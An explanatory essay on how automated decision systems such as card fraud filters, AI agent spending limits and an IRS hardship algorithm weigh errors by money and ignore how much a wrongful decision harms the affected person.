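# Automated decisions that cannot see how much an error matters to the affected person

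## How an automated decision weighs its two kinds of error

An automated decision system is software that fully or almost fully determines what happens to a person, such as whether a card payment goes through, whether a benefit continues, whether an insurer pays for a treatment, or whose request for help comes first. Its builders know that some decisions will be wrong, and they usually weigh a mistake by something they can measure, most often an amount of money. But the system normally has no measure of how much the mistake matters to the person affected.

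A fraud filter might rate two legitimate $80 card payments as somewhat suspicious and block them both. The payments are to the same large retailer, which has an electronics department and a pharmacy counter. One buyer wants headphones. The other has type 1 diabetes, is down to the last doses of insulin, and has no second card and no wages until Friday. The headphones buyer is annoyed, rings the bank and tries again the next day. The insulin buyer may go without and could then develop diabetic ketoacidosis, which Morey-Vargas (2025) places among the most severe high-blood-sugar emergencies.

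A basic card record doesn't show what was bought. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics examined such records to see whether they could supplement its household spending surveys, and found that they give the business, a code for the type of business, the date and the amount. A $40.15 payment at a gas station appears as gas station spending whether the driver bought fuel, cigarettes, soft drinks or all three. A stand-alone pharmacy would have a more specific code than a general retailer, but the code would be the same for insulin and shampoo.

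### From a probability to an action

Most of these systems work in two steps. First, a statistical model fitted to past cases estimates a probability, such as the probability that a payment is fraudulent. The system then acts if the estimate is above a threshold.

Radar, Stripe's fraud filter for businesses that take payments online, gives each card payment a score from 0 to 99 for the likelihood of fraud, according to Stripe's documentation, *Risk setting and risk controls*. The merchant picks one of three settings, ranging from maximum protection to maximum revenue, and the blocking thresholds change to match. When a merchant changes the setting, Stripe projects how much fraud the new setting would stop and how many payments the business would accept. Both projections are about the merchant. The second reflects lost sales, but not what buyers lose when those sales don't go through.

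Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A wrongful block, or false positive, is an action against someone who did nothing wrong or was entitled to what they asked for, such as freezing an honest payment. A miss, or false negative, is a failure to act where action was due, such as letting a fraudulent payment through. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds wrongful blocks, and raising it does the reverse, so someone has to decide how many wrongful blocks to accept for each miss prevented.

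The standard way to decide is an old rule from statistical decision theory, which the computer scientist Charles Elkan restated for machine learning. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a cost matrix, a table giving the cost of each combination of decision and true state. If correct decisions cost nothing, the matrix for a card payment looks like this:

| | Payment is fraudulent | Payment is honest |
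|---|---|---|
| Block | 0 | C(wrongful block) |
| Approve | C(miss) | 0 |

The rule is to take whichever action has the lower expected cost. Let *p* be the estimated probability of fraud. Blocking goes wrong only if the payment is honest, which has probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(wrongful block). Approving goes wrong only if the payment is fraudulent, so its expected cost is *p* × C(miss). Blocking is the cheaper action when

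(1 − *p*) × C(wrongful block) < *p* × C(miss),

and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > C(wrongful block) / [C(wrongful block) + C(miss)].

Suppose a wrongful block causes a loss of 10 and a miss causes a loss of 90. The threshold for blocking is then 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%. At that probability, blocking and approving have the same expected loss, since 0.9 × 10 and 0.1 × 90 both equal 9. At 20%, the expected loss is 8 for blocking and 18 for approving, so the system blocks.

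Elkan points out that it can be rational to refuse a payment that is most likely legitimate. With a threshold of 10%, the filter blocks every payment that has a 15% chance of being fraudulent, even though about 85 out of a hundred such payments are honest. The filter is applying the rule correctly when it blocks those 85, because missing a fraudulent payment costs nine times as much as blocking an honest one.

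Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so costs of 1 and 9 give the same 10%. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), for example, considers whether a deceased-donor kidney should stay in the normal sequence of offers or leave it. The paper sets the cost of wrongly keeping a kidney in sequence at 1 and the cost of wrongly taking one out at β, which makes the threshold for keeping it 1/(1 + β). Its main results use β = 0.5, so a kidney stays in sequence only if the probability that it belongs there is at least two thirds.

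*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives a fuller version in which correct decisions also bring benefits. The numerator is then the benefit of rightly leaving someone alone plus the cost of wrongly acting, and the denominator is the sum of all four costs and benefits. The paper applies this to detaining defendants before trial. If preventing a crime is worth twice what it costs to detain a person, the rule is to detain anyone with at least a 50% chance of committing one.

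### What the stake depends on

Elkan says that costs "are not necessarily monetary" and gives wasted time and the severity of an illness as alternatives. In practice, people tend to measure costs in money. Bench (2026), in *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, applies the threshold rule to wearable devices that detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Bench names lives saved and quality of life as possible measures of cost, but chooses money because other screening studies do and because saving money is a main motive for using AI in health care.

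Money here is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on machine learning in decisions about people, observes that decision makers mostly choose a target they already have data for. Its examples include arrests used as a proxy for crimes, and a health system that used patients' past costs as a proxy for their need for care. The second proxy led the system to underestimate how much Black patients would benefit from extra help, because they had cost less to treat than other patients who were equally ill.

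When a decision is wrong, the proxy stands in for the stake, which is how much worse off the error leaves the affected person, given their circumstances at that moment. The same purchase can therefore carry different stakes. If the insulin buyer has a second card, or two weeks' supply in the fridge, the wrongful block only delays them by ten minutes. If the headphones buyer starts a job in telephone support the next morning and must bring a headset, blocking the headphones matters more than blocking the insulin. An itemised receipt would help less than one might expect, because it would show what people bought but not what they could fall back on.

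Automated decisions normally lack information about how much an error matters to the affected person. Stripe's *Supported attributes* lists what merchants can use when they write their own blocking rules for Radar. These are the amount, the card, billing and shipping addresses, the distance between them, the browser, the internet connection, and counts of earlier payments, refunds and disputes. The list has no entry for why the buyer needs the purchase or whether they could pay another way. The closest entry is a free-text description, for which Stripe gives the example "payment for order #12". Radar's own models may use more data than merchants can, but a merchant who wanted to be more lenient with urgent purchases would have very little data to base a rule on.

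Software that decides about benefits or care often does collect information about personal circumstances, but it can still miss what matters. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* explains that automation requires an institution to fix in advance every criterion it will consider, so people can supply only evidence that fits an existing field. One system that assessed sick people for a state-provided caregiver had a field for foot problems. An assessor recorded no foot problems for an amputee, and a human reader would have seen at once why the amputation mattered.

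### Three different faults

When a wrongful block does serious damage, the cause can lie in three places, and a repair for one does nothing for the others.

The model may estimate the probability badly. The threshold rule needs calibrated probabilities, which means that among payments rated at 10%, about one in ten should turn out to be fraudulent. Scores that only put cases in the right order are not enough, as *To do or not to do* (2021) notes. Calibration can also fail once a system is in use. Bench tested a heartbeat model on 15,377 recordings, then added random noise to them to imitate poor equipment, and the probabilities became less reliable. False positives rose from 409 to 3,746. Precision, the share of flagged cases that the system rightly flagged, fell from 85% to 44%. Recall, the share of cases needing a flag that got one, rose from 40% to 51%, which on its own would have looked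 like an improvement. The remedies are better data and recalibration. Neither would help the insulin buyer much, because even a perfectly accurate probability of fraud does not show how a block would affect the buyer.

A decision can also go wrong when the probabilities are sound but the costs are wrong. In Elkan's card example, refusing an honest customer costs $20 for the annoyance, and approving a fraudulent payment costs the amount of the payment, which the bank has to cover. For an $80 payment, leaving aside any gain from correct decisions, the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud is above 20 / (20 + 80), or 20%. If the bank carelessly entered $5 for the annoyance, this threshold would fall to about 6%, and the bank would turn away many customers it would have done better to keep. Some errors in the cost matrix leave the threshold unchanged. Elkan criticises a set of German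 loan data whose matrix counts the profit forgone on a rejected good customer as a cost but leaves out the profit earned on an accepted one. This distorts the bank's totals, but the threshold is one in six either way.

A system can also leave out a cost entirely. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, call this "omitted payoff bias", in which the system pursues one measured outcome and falls short of the larger goal. Tools that advise on pretrial release predict crime and failure to appear in court, whereas a human judge might also consider the defendant's well-being, or whether someone depends on the defendant for care. Whether an omission is a mistake depends on whose costs the matrix is meant to include. The $20 in the card example is a loss to the bank, and a bank that cares only about its own losses has made no mistake by its own standards.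 Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that the best lending threshold for a bank may not be the best one for society.

Even when the probabilities are accurate and the bank has counted its customers' losses honestly, one fault remains. The system uses an average loss, but losses vary between people. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks a hundred customers. Ninety-nine of them lose the equivalent of $5 in time and annoyance, and one, who needed insulin, suffers harm equivalent to $1,505. The average is $20. The matrix records that average correctly, but it overstates the loss for ninety-nine customers and greatly understates it for the one who needed insulin.

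Standard performance measures hide how much an error matters to the person affected. Mitchell and colleagues point out that these measures treat wrongly refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it as equally harmful for every applicant. Their counterexample compares a loan for education with a loan of similar size for a vacation home. Similarly, a filter can have excellent precision and recall even if its few wrongful blocks fall on the people least able to bear them, because these measures give every wrongful block the same weight.

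The theory does not require equal costs. Corbett-Davies and Goel state that a single threshold gives the best decision for each person only if the risk estimates are right and the costs and benefits are the same for everyone. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that when costs differ from case to case, each record needs its own threshold. Elkan's card matrix varies only the bank's costs. The cost of a miss depends on the size of the payment, which is easy to get from the transaction, but the cost of a wrongful block is $20 for every customer. That fixed figure, more than bad prediction or careless bookkeeping, is why the two $80 payments look alike.

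The people who design and regulate such systems have four options. They can keep scoring errors by the money involved, because the system can observe the amount. They can adjust the threshold when there is a hardship signal, meaning any information, inferred or declared, suggesting that an error would hurt this person unusually badly. They can decide first and rely on appeal, in which the affected person asks for a second look at the decision. This allows interim harm, the harm suffered between a wrong decision and its correction, which later repayment may not undo. Or they can make every error milder, for instance by asking a cardholder to confirm a doubtful payment instead of refusing it.

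## The case for scoring errors by the money involved

Scoring errors by money is the easiest method for an institution to adopt, because every payment record already contains the amount. It also improves on counting errors. Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, notes that the usual performance measures treat a missed $5 fraud and a missed $5,000 fraud as the same event. A system that uses the amount can at least give the larger loss more weight.

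### Blocking when the probability exceeds c/A

*Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and Ottersten, 2015) and *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) use the same cost matrix. A missed fraud costs the amount of the payment, *A*. Every alert, even a correct one, costs the bank a fixed fee, *c*, for investigating the payment and contacting the cardholder.

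| | Payment is fraudulent | Payment is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Block | *c* | *c* |
| Approve | *A* | 0 |

Blocking therefore costs *c* whatever the truth is, while approving has an expected cost of *p* × *A*, where *p* is again the probability of fraud. The rule of taking the cheaper action becomes: block when

*p* > *c*/*A*.

Höppner and colleagues give the example of a €1,000 payment with a 10% chance of being fraudulent and a handling fee of €10. Approving it has an expected cost of €100 and blocking it costs €10, so the bank should block.

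Suppose the fee is $4. The filter blocks an $80 payment if the probability of fraud is above 5%, and a $1,200 rent payment if it is above 0.33%, or 1 in 300. Rent is often a tenant's largest payment of the month, so the filter will block it on weaker suspicion than any of their other payments. A payment of $4 or less always goes through, because its threshold is at least 100%.

Of 300 rent payments that sit exactly at the threshold, about one is fraudulent. Blocking all 300 costs the bank $1,200 in fees and prevents one theft of $1,200, so the bank breaks even. But the filter has also stopped 299 honest tenants from paying their rent. If this hurts any of them at all, blocking has done more harm than good. The matrix omits this harm because its entry for blocking an honest payment contains only the bank's fee.

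Höppner and colleagues are aware of the gap. They say that their method works with any cost matrix, and that one could replace the fixed fee for false positives with a cost that reflects the friction the cardholder experiences. If *h* is the harm to an honest customer, on top of the fee, the threshold becomes

*p* > (*c* + *h*) / (*A* + *h*).

Including *h* gives the two $80 payments from the previous section different thresholds. If a block does the headphones buyer harm equivalent to $5 in lost time and annoyance, the threshold is 9/85, or about 11%. If it does the insulin buyer harm equivalent to $1,505, the threshold is 1,509/1,585, or about 95%. The formula can therefore account for harm to the customer, but the bank has no value to enter for *h*. Leaving it out is the same as setting it to zero, which gives both buyers a threshold of 5%.

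### How much money the method saves

Correa Bahnsen and colleagues tested their approach on 236,735 card payments made between January 2012 and June 2013 through a large European processor. About 1.5% were fraudulent. They measured savings as the share of fraud costs a method avoids, after handling fees, compared with having no detection. A standard random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, saved 33.4%. Training it on a balanced sample of honest and fraudulent payments saved 56.8%. Keeping the original training data and choosing the cheaper action for each payment saved 64.1%. The best of their own methods, which also considered costs when building the trees, saved 73.5%.

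The model with the highest F1 score, a conventional measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall, did much worse. It was a decision tree, and it saved only 31.7%.

Höppner and colleagues made a narrower comparison, between ordinary training and training that directly minimises expected cost. They applied the *c*/*A* threshold to every model. One dataset held 284,807 card payments from two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. On average, the cost-based version of logistic regression was €2,005.83 cheaper than the ordinary one, and the cost-based version of boosted decision trees was €169.44 cheaper. The other dataset held 31,763 transfers from a large bank, of which 506 were fraudulent. The gains there were €0.62 and €3.25 per transfer, respectively. The researchers point out that small gains add up at a bank with over 100,000 transactions a day. That may be optimistic,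 since fraud was about nine times as common in the bank's sample as in the card data.

These savings are real money, but they are calculated from the same matrix that the methods minimise. A method that hurt twice as many honest customers would still count as better if it saved the bank one more euro after fees.

Wu later measured the trade-off on a real set of online card payments by flagging the riskiest 1%. Ranking payments by fraud score alone caught 18.8% of the fraudulent money. Multiplying each score by the amount caught 38.4%, more than any method that used the amount in training. However, honest customers' share of the flagged money rose from 11% to 67%. Multiplying by the square root of the amount was a reasonable compromise. It caught 33.5% of the fraudulent money and ranked payments more accurately.

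Scoring by amount also has a weakness even if the only aim is to limit the bank's losses. Wickramanayake, Kapugama Geeganage and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* that thieves often test a stolen card with one or two small payments, which a purely amount-based matrix may let through. In the card data that Höppner and colleagues used, a third of the fraudulent payments were below about €1.10. With a €10 fee, the rule would block none of these. Some researchers therefore set the cost of a miss at the card's remaining credit, because a thief could spend all of it. This deals with test payments, but it still measures money and gives the most weight to the cards with the most remaining credit.

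The amount is still used as a proxy. *From Prediction to Decision* (2026) sorts card payments into 32 bands by amount and uses the band as a "severity proxy for the transaction's stake". Every method that applies the cost-based threshold lets a payment pass if its stake on this scale is zero.

### Spending limits for AI agents

A similar rule appears in work on AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan a task, act with tools such as a browser or a payment account, check the result and repeat. People can't review every step, so the designer has to decide when the agent should stop and ask. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) compares the cost of a person's time with the cost of a wrong action. The agent should hand over when its confidence is below

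1 − (cost of human time / cost of a wrong action).

The system should hand over to a human when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of human time divided by the cost of a wrong action. This is the same threshold as *c*/*A*, with the cost of human time replacing the handling fee *c* and the cost of a wrong action replacing the amount *A*.

In practice, designers may fall back on a spending limit. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a rule under which an agent asks a human if its chance of success is too low, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost exceeds an "autonomous spending limit". *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a purchasing agent about to submit a $45,000 order. The order is irreversible and above a $10,000 limit, so the agent suspends it until a manager approves.

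A fraud filter that scores by money is strictest with large payments. A spending limit fails in the opposite way, by letting cheap actions through. Suppose someone asks an agent to trim their household bills and lets it act alone on anything under $100. The agent finds the $15-a-month plan that delivers the person's insulin, but the plan looks like a duplicate, and the agent is 90% sure that the person no longer needs it. Because the agent is confident, the amount is small, and cancelling looks reversible (the person can sign up again), the case may not set off any of Roitman's triggers. The person may not notice until the delivery doesn't come.

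The formula in *Act or Escalate?* would catch this mistake, but only if the loss from an error is set correctly. Suppose a review takes $5 of someone's time. If a wrong cancellation counts as a $15 loss, the agent should ask when its confidence is below 67%, so at 90% it goes ahead. If the loss counts as $1,505, the agent should ask below 99.7%, so at 90% it stops to ask. A spending limit, however low, can't catch important actions that have no price, such as declining a medical appointment.

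Requiring approval for a list of irreversible actions would catch some of the errors that scoring by money misses. Roitman's examples include sending emails, deleting files and making purchases, so an agent that followed them strictly would ask before buying anything, however cheap. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling company agents, lists permanently blocking a bank account and high-value transactions as examples of actions that need human approval. That could protect a customer with $40 in the account as well as one with $40,000. But the same design lets agents perform low-risk, reversible operations without approval, and a three-day hold might qualify because the bank can lift it, even if the hold makes the customer miss a rent deadline, which the bank can't undo.

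Where the limit is set matters because there may be no second check. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites an international scientific assessment which found that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail.

### Why designers keep using money

The most practical argument for scoring errors by the transaction amount is that the amount is usually available. Wickramanayake and colleagues reviewed 45 papers on card fraud and concluded that the transaction value is the most convenient measure of cost, because almost every payment dataset includes it. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026), a study of Bitcoin fraud detection, used a dataset with no usable amounts, so it tested several ratios between the cost of a missed fraud and the cost of a false alarm. As the ratio rose, models that caught more fraud overtook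 one that raised fewer false alarms. Without cost figures, it is therefore hard to say which model a bank should use.

The amount is also easy to check. An auditor with the payment log and the handling fee can recompute the threshold for any payment, and a customer can hardly dispute that their rent was $1,200. A claim that a payment was urgent would be much harder to verify. But the auditor still has to trust the estimated probability, and the bank chooses the fee. Increasing the fee from $4 to $10 raises the threshold for that rent payment from 0.33% to 0.83%.

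Privacy is another reason to score errors by the money involved. To treat the insulin buyer differently, the bank would have to know or infer something about their health, and perhaps about their savings and other cards. It can apply the *c*/*A* rule without any of this information. The rule also treats everyone alike, in the sense that two payments of the same size and estimated risk get the same answer, whoever makes them. Whether that is the right kind of equality is a separate ethical question.

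I find the argument from the victims of fraud the hardest to dismiss.

Fraud can ruin people who have little money, and a tenant who loses $1,200 to a thief may be unable to pay the rent. Wickramanayake and colleagues point out that a single missed fraud can cost a cardholder their entire balance. In the bank data that Höppner and colleagues used, about two thirds of the fraudulent transfers were above €1,999, and a third were above €5,000. A filter that is strict about large payments targets the largest thefts. If the bank refunds the theft, it bears the loss, but the customer may still be short of money until the refund arrives.

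This is a good reason to set a high cost for a miss, but not to set the customer's cost of a wrongful block at zero, since the same tenant can suffer from either error. The formula in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) allows the costs of both false positives and misses to vary from case to case, so a bank could count both.

### Costs that fall on other people

Designers' incentives can explain this omission. A bank that has to cover a missed fraud sees the loss in its own accounts, but the late fee on a tenant's rent appears only in the tenant's. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that designers have an incentive to choose cheap and convenient proxies when the harm from errors falls on the people being judged, or on society. Designers may also put too much effort into preventing the errors that others will notice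 and blame them for. The paper gives the example of a public official who worries more about releasing a defendant who reoffends than about detaining people unnecessarily. It stresses that this requires only incentives that differ from the public interest, not bad intentions.

They propose treating a large imbalance between the two types of error as a warning sign. If a system shows one, the law should presume that its operator owes the public more information, unless the operator can justify withholding it. A *c*/*A* filter could easily show such an imbalance for large payments, with few misses and many wrongful blocks. The bank could defend the imbalance by producing the cost matrix, but that would also reveal that the matrix leaves out the customer's costs.

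Defenders can reply that some of these harms also lose the company money. A customer whose card is declined at the checkout may switch to another provider, and regulators can fine the company, as they have fined US banks over frozen accounts. A company seeking long-term profit would therefore have reason to avoid wrongful blocks.

Amazon's fraud system shows that this can happen. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) considers investigating any order whose price times its probability of fraud exceeds a fixed limit, which is the *c*/*A* rule in another form. The paper calls this "straightforward (but wrong)" because expensive orders would almost always be investigated, making honest customers wait. Its own rule also includes the profit on an honest sale and a friction cost, which is either the drop in the customer's long-term value to the company or the price of a coupon to make up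 for the delay.

The difference is large. The table below uses a $4 handling fee throughout. The middle column uses the earlier formula and adds $20 of harm to an honest customer. The last column applies Amazon's rule with a 10% profit margin and $20 of friction.

| Amount | *c*/*A* rule | With $20 of customer harm | With 10% margin and $20 of friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 20% | 60% | 65% |
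| $80 | 5% | 24% | 32% |
| $400 | 1% | 5.7% | 15% |
| $1,200 | 0.33% | 2.0% | 12% |

For a $1,200 order, most of the improvement comes from the profit margin. A shop that wrongly holds up a large sale risks losing a large profit, so its threshold never falls below the margin. A bank earns much less than 10% on a rent payment, so its threshold would stay closer to the 2% in the middle column.

Friction in Amazon's rule also measures the company's loss, which can be very different from the customer's. Someone who goes without insulin but keeps their account costs the company almost nothing, while someone who closes their account over a delayed pair of shoes may cost it a lot. Customers with little money to spend are usually worth less to a company, so a friction cost tailored to each customer could give the least protection to people who have no other way to pay. A benefits agency faces even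 less pressure to avoid these errors, because the people it wrongly cuts off can't take their claim to a competitor.

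## The case for adjusting the threshold to the person's hardship

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that how sure we must be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The drug hypothesis should require much stronger evidence, because a mistake could kill someone.

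Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the choice to those who know the stakes. One finding can inform many decisions, and the scientist can't foresee them all. A test on a batch of vaccine might inform a decision about giving it to children or to laboratory animals. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that reporting a probability of 40% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 40%. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence in a hypothesis is different from accepting a further hypothesis about its probability.

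Automated systems divide the work as Jeffrey does, with a model estimating the probability and a separate threshold turning it into an action. But Jeffrey's reply assumes that whoever makes the choice knows the stakes. When a fraud model rates a payment at 40%, neither the model nor the bank that sets the threshold has information about the buyer's need for insulin. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes the simplest decision rule as one uniform threshold for everybody. Such a rule would set the same threshold for the drug as for the belt buckles.

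### What it is worth to know the stake

The threshold from the previous section is (*c* + *h*) / (*A* + *h*). For an $80 payment (*A*) with a $4 handling fee (*c*), the threshold is 10.6% if a block does an honest customer $5 of harm (*h*) and 86.9% if the harm is $500.

Suppose that a wrongful block would cause $5 of harm to 95% of customers and $500 to the other 5%. All figures in this example are illustrative. The model gives a payment a 40% chance of being fraudulent. Approving it has an expected cost of 0.4 × $80, or $32, whoever the customer is. Blocking it costs the $4 fee plus a 60% chance of harming an honest customer, for an expected total of $7 if the customer is low-stakes and $304 if the customer is high-stakes.

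A filter that can't distinguish the two groups has to compare average costs. Blocking everyone costs 0.95 × $7 + 0.05 × $304, or $21.85 per payment. This is less than the $32 cost of approving a payment, so the filter blocks them all. If it had each customer's *h*, it would block the low-stakes customers and approve the others, at an average cost of 0.95 × $7 + 0.05 × $32, or $8.25. Using *h* would therefore save $13.60 per payment.

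The value depends on how suspicious the payment is:

| Probability of fraud | Best action without knowing *h* | Average cost | Average cost if *h* is known | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Approve | $4.00 | $4.00 | $0 |
| 20% | Approve | $16.00 | $8.40 | $7.60 |
| 40% | Block | $21.85 | $8.25 | $13.60 |
| 60% | Block | $15.90 | $8.10 | $7.80 |
| 90% | Block | $6.98 | $6.98 | $0 |

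At 5% and 90%, both groups get the same answer, so the bank would gain nothing by asking about anyone's circumstances. It could limit its questions to the doubtful payments in between, which would also intrude on fewer people. At 20%, a filter without information about the stakes approves everyone to protect the few with a lot to lose. Adding that information makes the filter stricter, because it can then block the other 95%.

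No real signal would identify every high-stakes customer. Suppose a hardship signal catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others, and the filter approves every flagged payment. At a 40% probability of fraud, the average cost is then about $13.35, which is $8.50 less than the cost of blocking everyone. Only three in ten flagged customers have high stakes, but the signal still saves money because approving a high-stakes customer's payment saves $272 on average, while approving a low-stakes customer's payment wastes $25. The signal would save money as long as it wrongly flagged no more than 45% of low-stakes customers.

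That tolerance depends on the high-stakes customers losing $500. If they would lose only $100, approving all the flagged payments would cost about $1.10 more per payment than blocking everyone, and the bank should ignore the signal. A rough signal is therefore good enough only if some people would suffer far more than the rest.

The calculation also assumes that fraud is equally likely among flagged and unflagged payments, which false claims of hardship could change.

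The savings go to customers, while the bank's own costs rise. Blocking everyone costs the bank $4 per payment in fees. With perfect knowledge of *h*, its costs rise to $5.40, because it approves some payments that turn out to be fraudulent. With the imperfect signal, they rise to $7.78. Customers gain much more than the bank loses, but a bank that counts only its own costs has no reason to look for the signal.

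### Where a figure for the harm could come from

Governments already adjust money for the circumstances of the person who gains or loses it. The UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, the Green Book, allows analysts to give more weight to a pound that goes to a poorer household. The method rests on the idea that an extra pound matters less the more a person already has. How quickly its value falls depends on a number called the elasticity of the marginal utility of income, which the 2022 edition puts at 1.3. The weight for a person is

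(median income / the person's income)^1.3.

Someone on half the median income gets a weight of 2^1.3, or about 2.5. Someone on twice the median gets about 0.4.

If a blocked payment leads to a $40 late fee, a customer on the median income suffers $40 of harm, and the threshold for blocking an $80 payment is 44/120, or about 37%. For a customer on half the median income, the same fee counts as about $98 of harm, and the threshold rises to 57%. The system would therefore block an $80 payment with a 40% probability of fraud for the first customer but approve it for the second.

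Income weights are easy to audit, and a bank that sees its customers' wages arrive could calculate them. But income doesn't reflect a sudden emergency. A well-paid engineer who is abroad with one card and almost no insulin left would get a weight below one, so the filter would treat the block as less serious than average. The weights also multiply a loss already expressed in dollars, so they don't help put a dollar figure on a night without insulin. The Treasury designed them for comparing the effects of policies on groups, where errors about individuals matter less.

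Another approach is to ask the people affected, as health economists do with a method called the standard gamble. A patient imagines a choice between living in a certain state of health and taking a treatment that will either cure them or kill them. The risk of death at which they find the two options equally good shows how bad they consider the state to be. A bank could instead ask customers how much they would pay to avoid a declined payment in various situations, but their answers would partly reflect how much money they have. Someone with $40 can't offer $500, however badly they need insulin. The standard gamble avoids this problem because patients answer with a risk of death instead of an amount of money.

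Surveys of this kind produce a value for a situation, such as running out of medicine with no other way to pay, but the system still has to identify who is in that situation. Some designers try to detect signs of need in people's messages. Others combine records an institution already holds. Baumann helped build a system of this type with the Department of Human Services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to reach people who might need rental assistance.

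Records can also show whether someone's income covers basic living costs, and the US tax system has tested this idea on a large scale.

### The tax hardship algorithm

People who can't pay their federal tax debt at once can ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for an instalment agreement to pay it monthly. If the debt is small enough and they can clear it within a set number of years, the IRS offers a "streamlined" agreement without checking their finances. This spares most people some paperwork, but it also lets people agree to payments that leave them too little for food or rent.

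US law already requires the IRS to release a levy (a seizure of property such as wages or money in a bank account) if it leaves someone unable to pay their reasonable basic living expenses. But taxpayers must raise their hardship and ask for relief themselves, as the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS that helps taxpayers and recommends reforms, points out in *Direct the IRS to Implement an Automated Formula to Identify Taxpayers*. It argues that whether people can afford to eat shouldn't depend on how well they know the agency's procedures.

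The office therefore built an algorithm to find people at risk and tested it in the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Can Systemically Identify Taxpayers at Risk of Economic Hardship* (2020). For income, the algorithm uses the total on a person's tax return or the total that employers, banks and others have reported to the IRS, whichever is larger. It then adds up the IRS's allowances for food and other basics, housing and utilities, transport and health care, based on the household's size and address and the taxpayer's age.

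The algorithm flags a person as at risk if their income is no higher than the allowances, unless it detects an asset, for example because they deduct mortgage interest or property tax, or someone else claims them as a dependant. In those cases, it treats them as able to pay. A flagged person would still owe the debt and could still make an agreement, but the flag would prompt the IRS to do a basic check of their finances first.

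To test the algorithm, the researchers used 242,085 agreements from fiscal years 2017 to 2020 that were not streamlined, meaning that the IRS should have examined the taxpayer's finances and found that they could pay. The algorithm also classified the taxpayer as able to pay in 82% of these cases, compared with 95% in an earlier sample of about 300 agreements. The researchers think the earlier rate was higher largely because that sample left out cases with no financial information in the file.

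### What an agreement rate hides

The IRS had judged every one of these taxpayers able to pay, so an agreement rate of 82% means that the algorithm flagged 18% of them when the IRS saw no problem. The rate can't show how often the algorithm misses people who are in hardship, because an algorithm that never flagged anyone would have scored 100%.

The study's other results show the same effect. Agreement rose to 86% when the researchers removed the allowance for owning a car, and to 96% when they counted only the minimum allowances that everyone receives. Lower allowances mean fewer flags, and with this sample fewer flags always mean more agreement. The minimal version would therefore score higher even if it missed many more people in hardship, although the Taxpayer Advocate Service presents the 96% as strong support for even this version.

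The average also hides large differences by income:

| Taxpayer's income | Agreements tested | Share in which the algorithm agreed that the person could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25,000 | 26,696 | 14% |
| $25,000 to $50,000 | 46,010 | 57% |
| $50,000 to $75,000 | 38,521 | 95% |
| $75,000 to $100,000 | 27,886 | almost 100% |
| Over $100,000 | 102,972 | almost 100% |

More than 40% of the taxpayers earned over $100,000, and the algorithm flagged just one of them. These easy cases raise the average rate of agreement between the algorithm and the IRS. Among people earning up to $50,000, for whom a hardship signal matters most, the two agreed only 41% of the time.

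If the IRS was right in every case, the algorithm wrongly flagged 86% of the people in the lowest group. Some of these flags probably were wrong. The algorithm relies on a tax return that can be up to two years old, and the person may have since moved somewhere cheaper or had a child leave home. It also doesn't account for cash income. For housing, the algorithm allows the maximum, whereas the IRS allows what people spend, up to that maximum.

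But the IRS may have been wrong too. An earlier review by the Advocate's office found that many agreements recorded as non-streamlined had no financial information in the file, so the IRS may never have checked whether those people could pay. In the lowest group, 37%, or 9,900 people, had recorded incomes below the minimum allowances. It is hard to believe that all of them had hidden income or smaller households than their returns showed.

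Researchers could measure misses by running the algorithm on people whom the IRS had examined and found unable to pay, or by following people after they sign an agreement. The study cites earlier research that used the second method and found that taxpayers with incomes at or below their allowances were 10% more likely to later fail to file or pay. This is some evidence that the flag detects real difficulty, although the difference is small. Payment records also don't identify people who keep up their payments by going without necessities.

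### A simpler filter

The IRS has used a cruder measure of hardship for years. In Tax Notes' *My IRS Wishlist for 2021 Part 2* (2021), a former National Taxpayer Advocate recalls that in 2001 the agency was about to take 15% of the monthly Social Security benefits of people with tax debts. It had apparently not studied whether they could live on the rest. After the Advocate objected, the IRS paused the plan and developed a low-income filter to exempt people who couldn't afford to pay.

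The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the first version for exempting many people who could pay and failing to exempt many who couldn't, and the IRS dropped it. In 2008 the Advocate's researchers showed that levies were again reaching people who couldn't cover basic living expenses. The IRS did not want to adopt their algorithm, but it agreed to exempt people with incomes below 250% of the federal poverty level.

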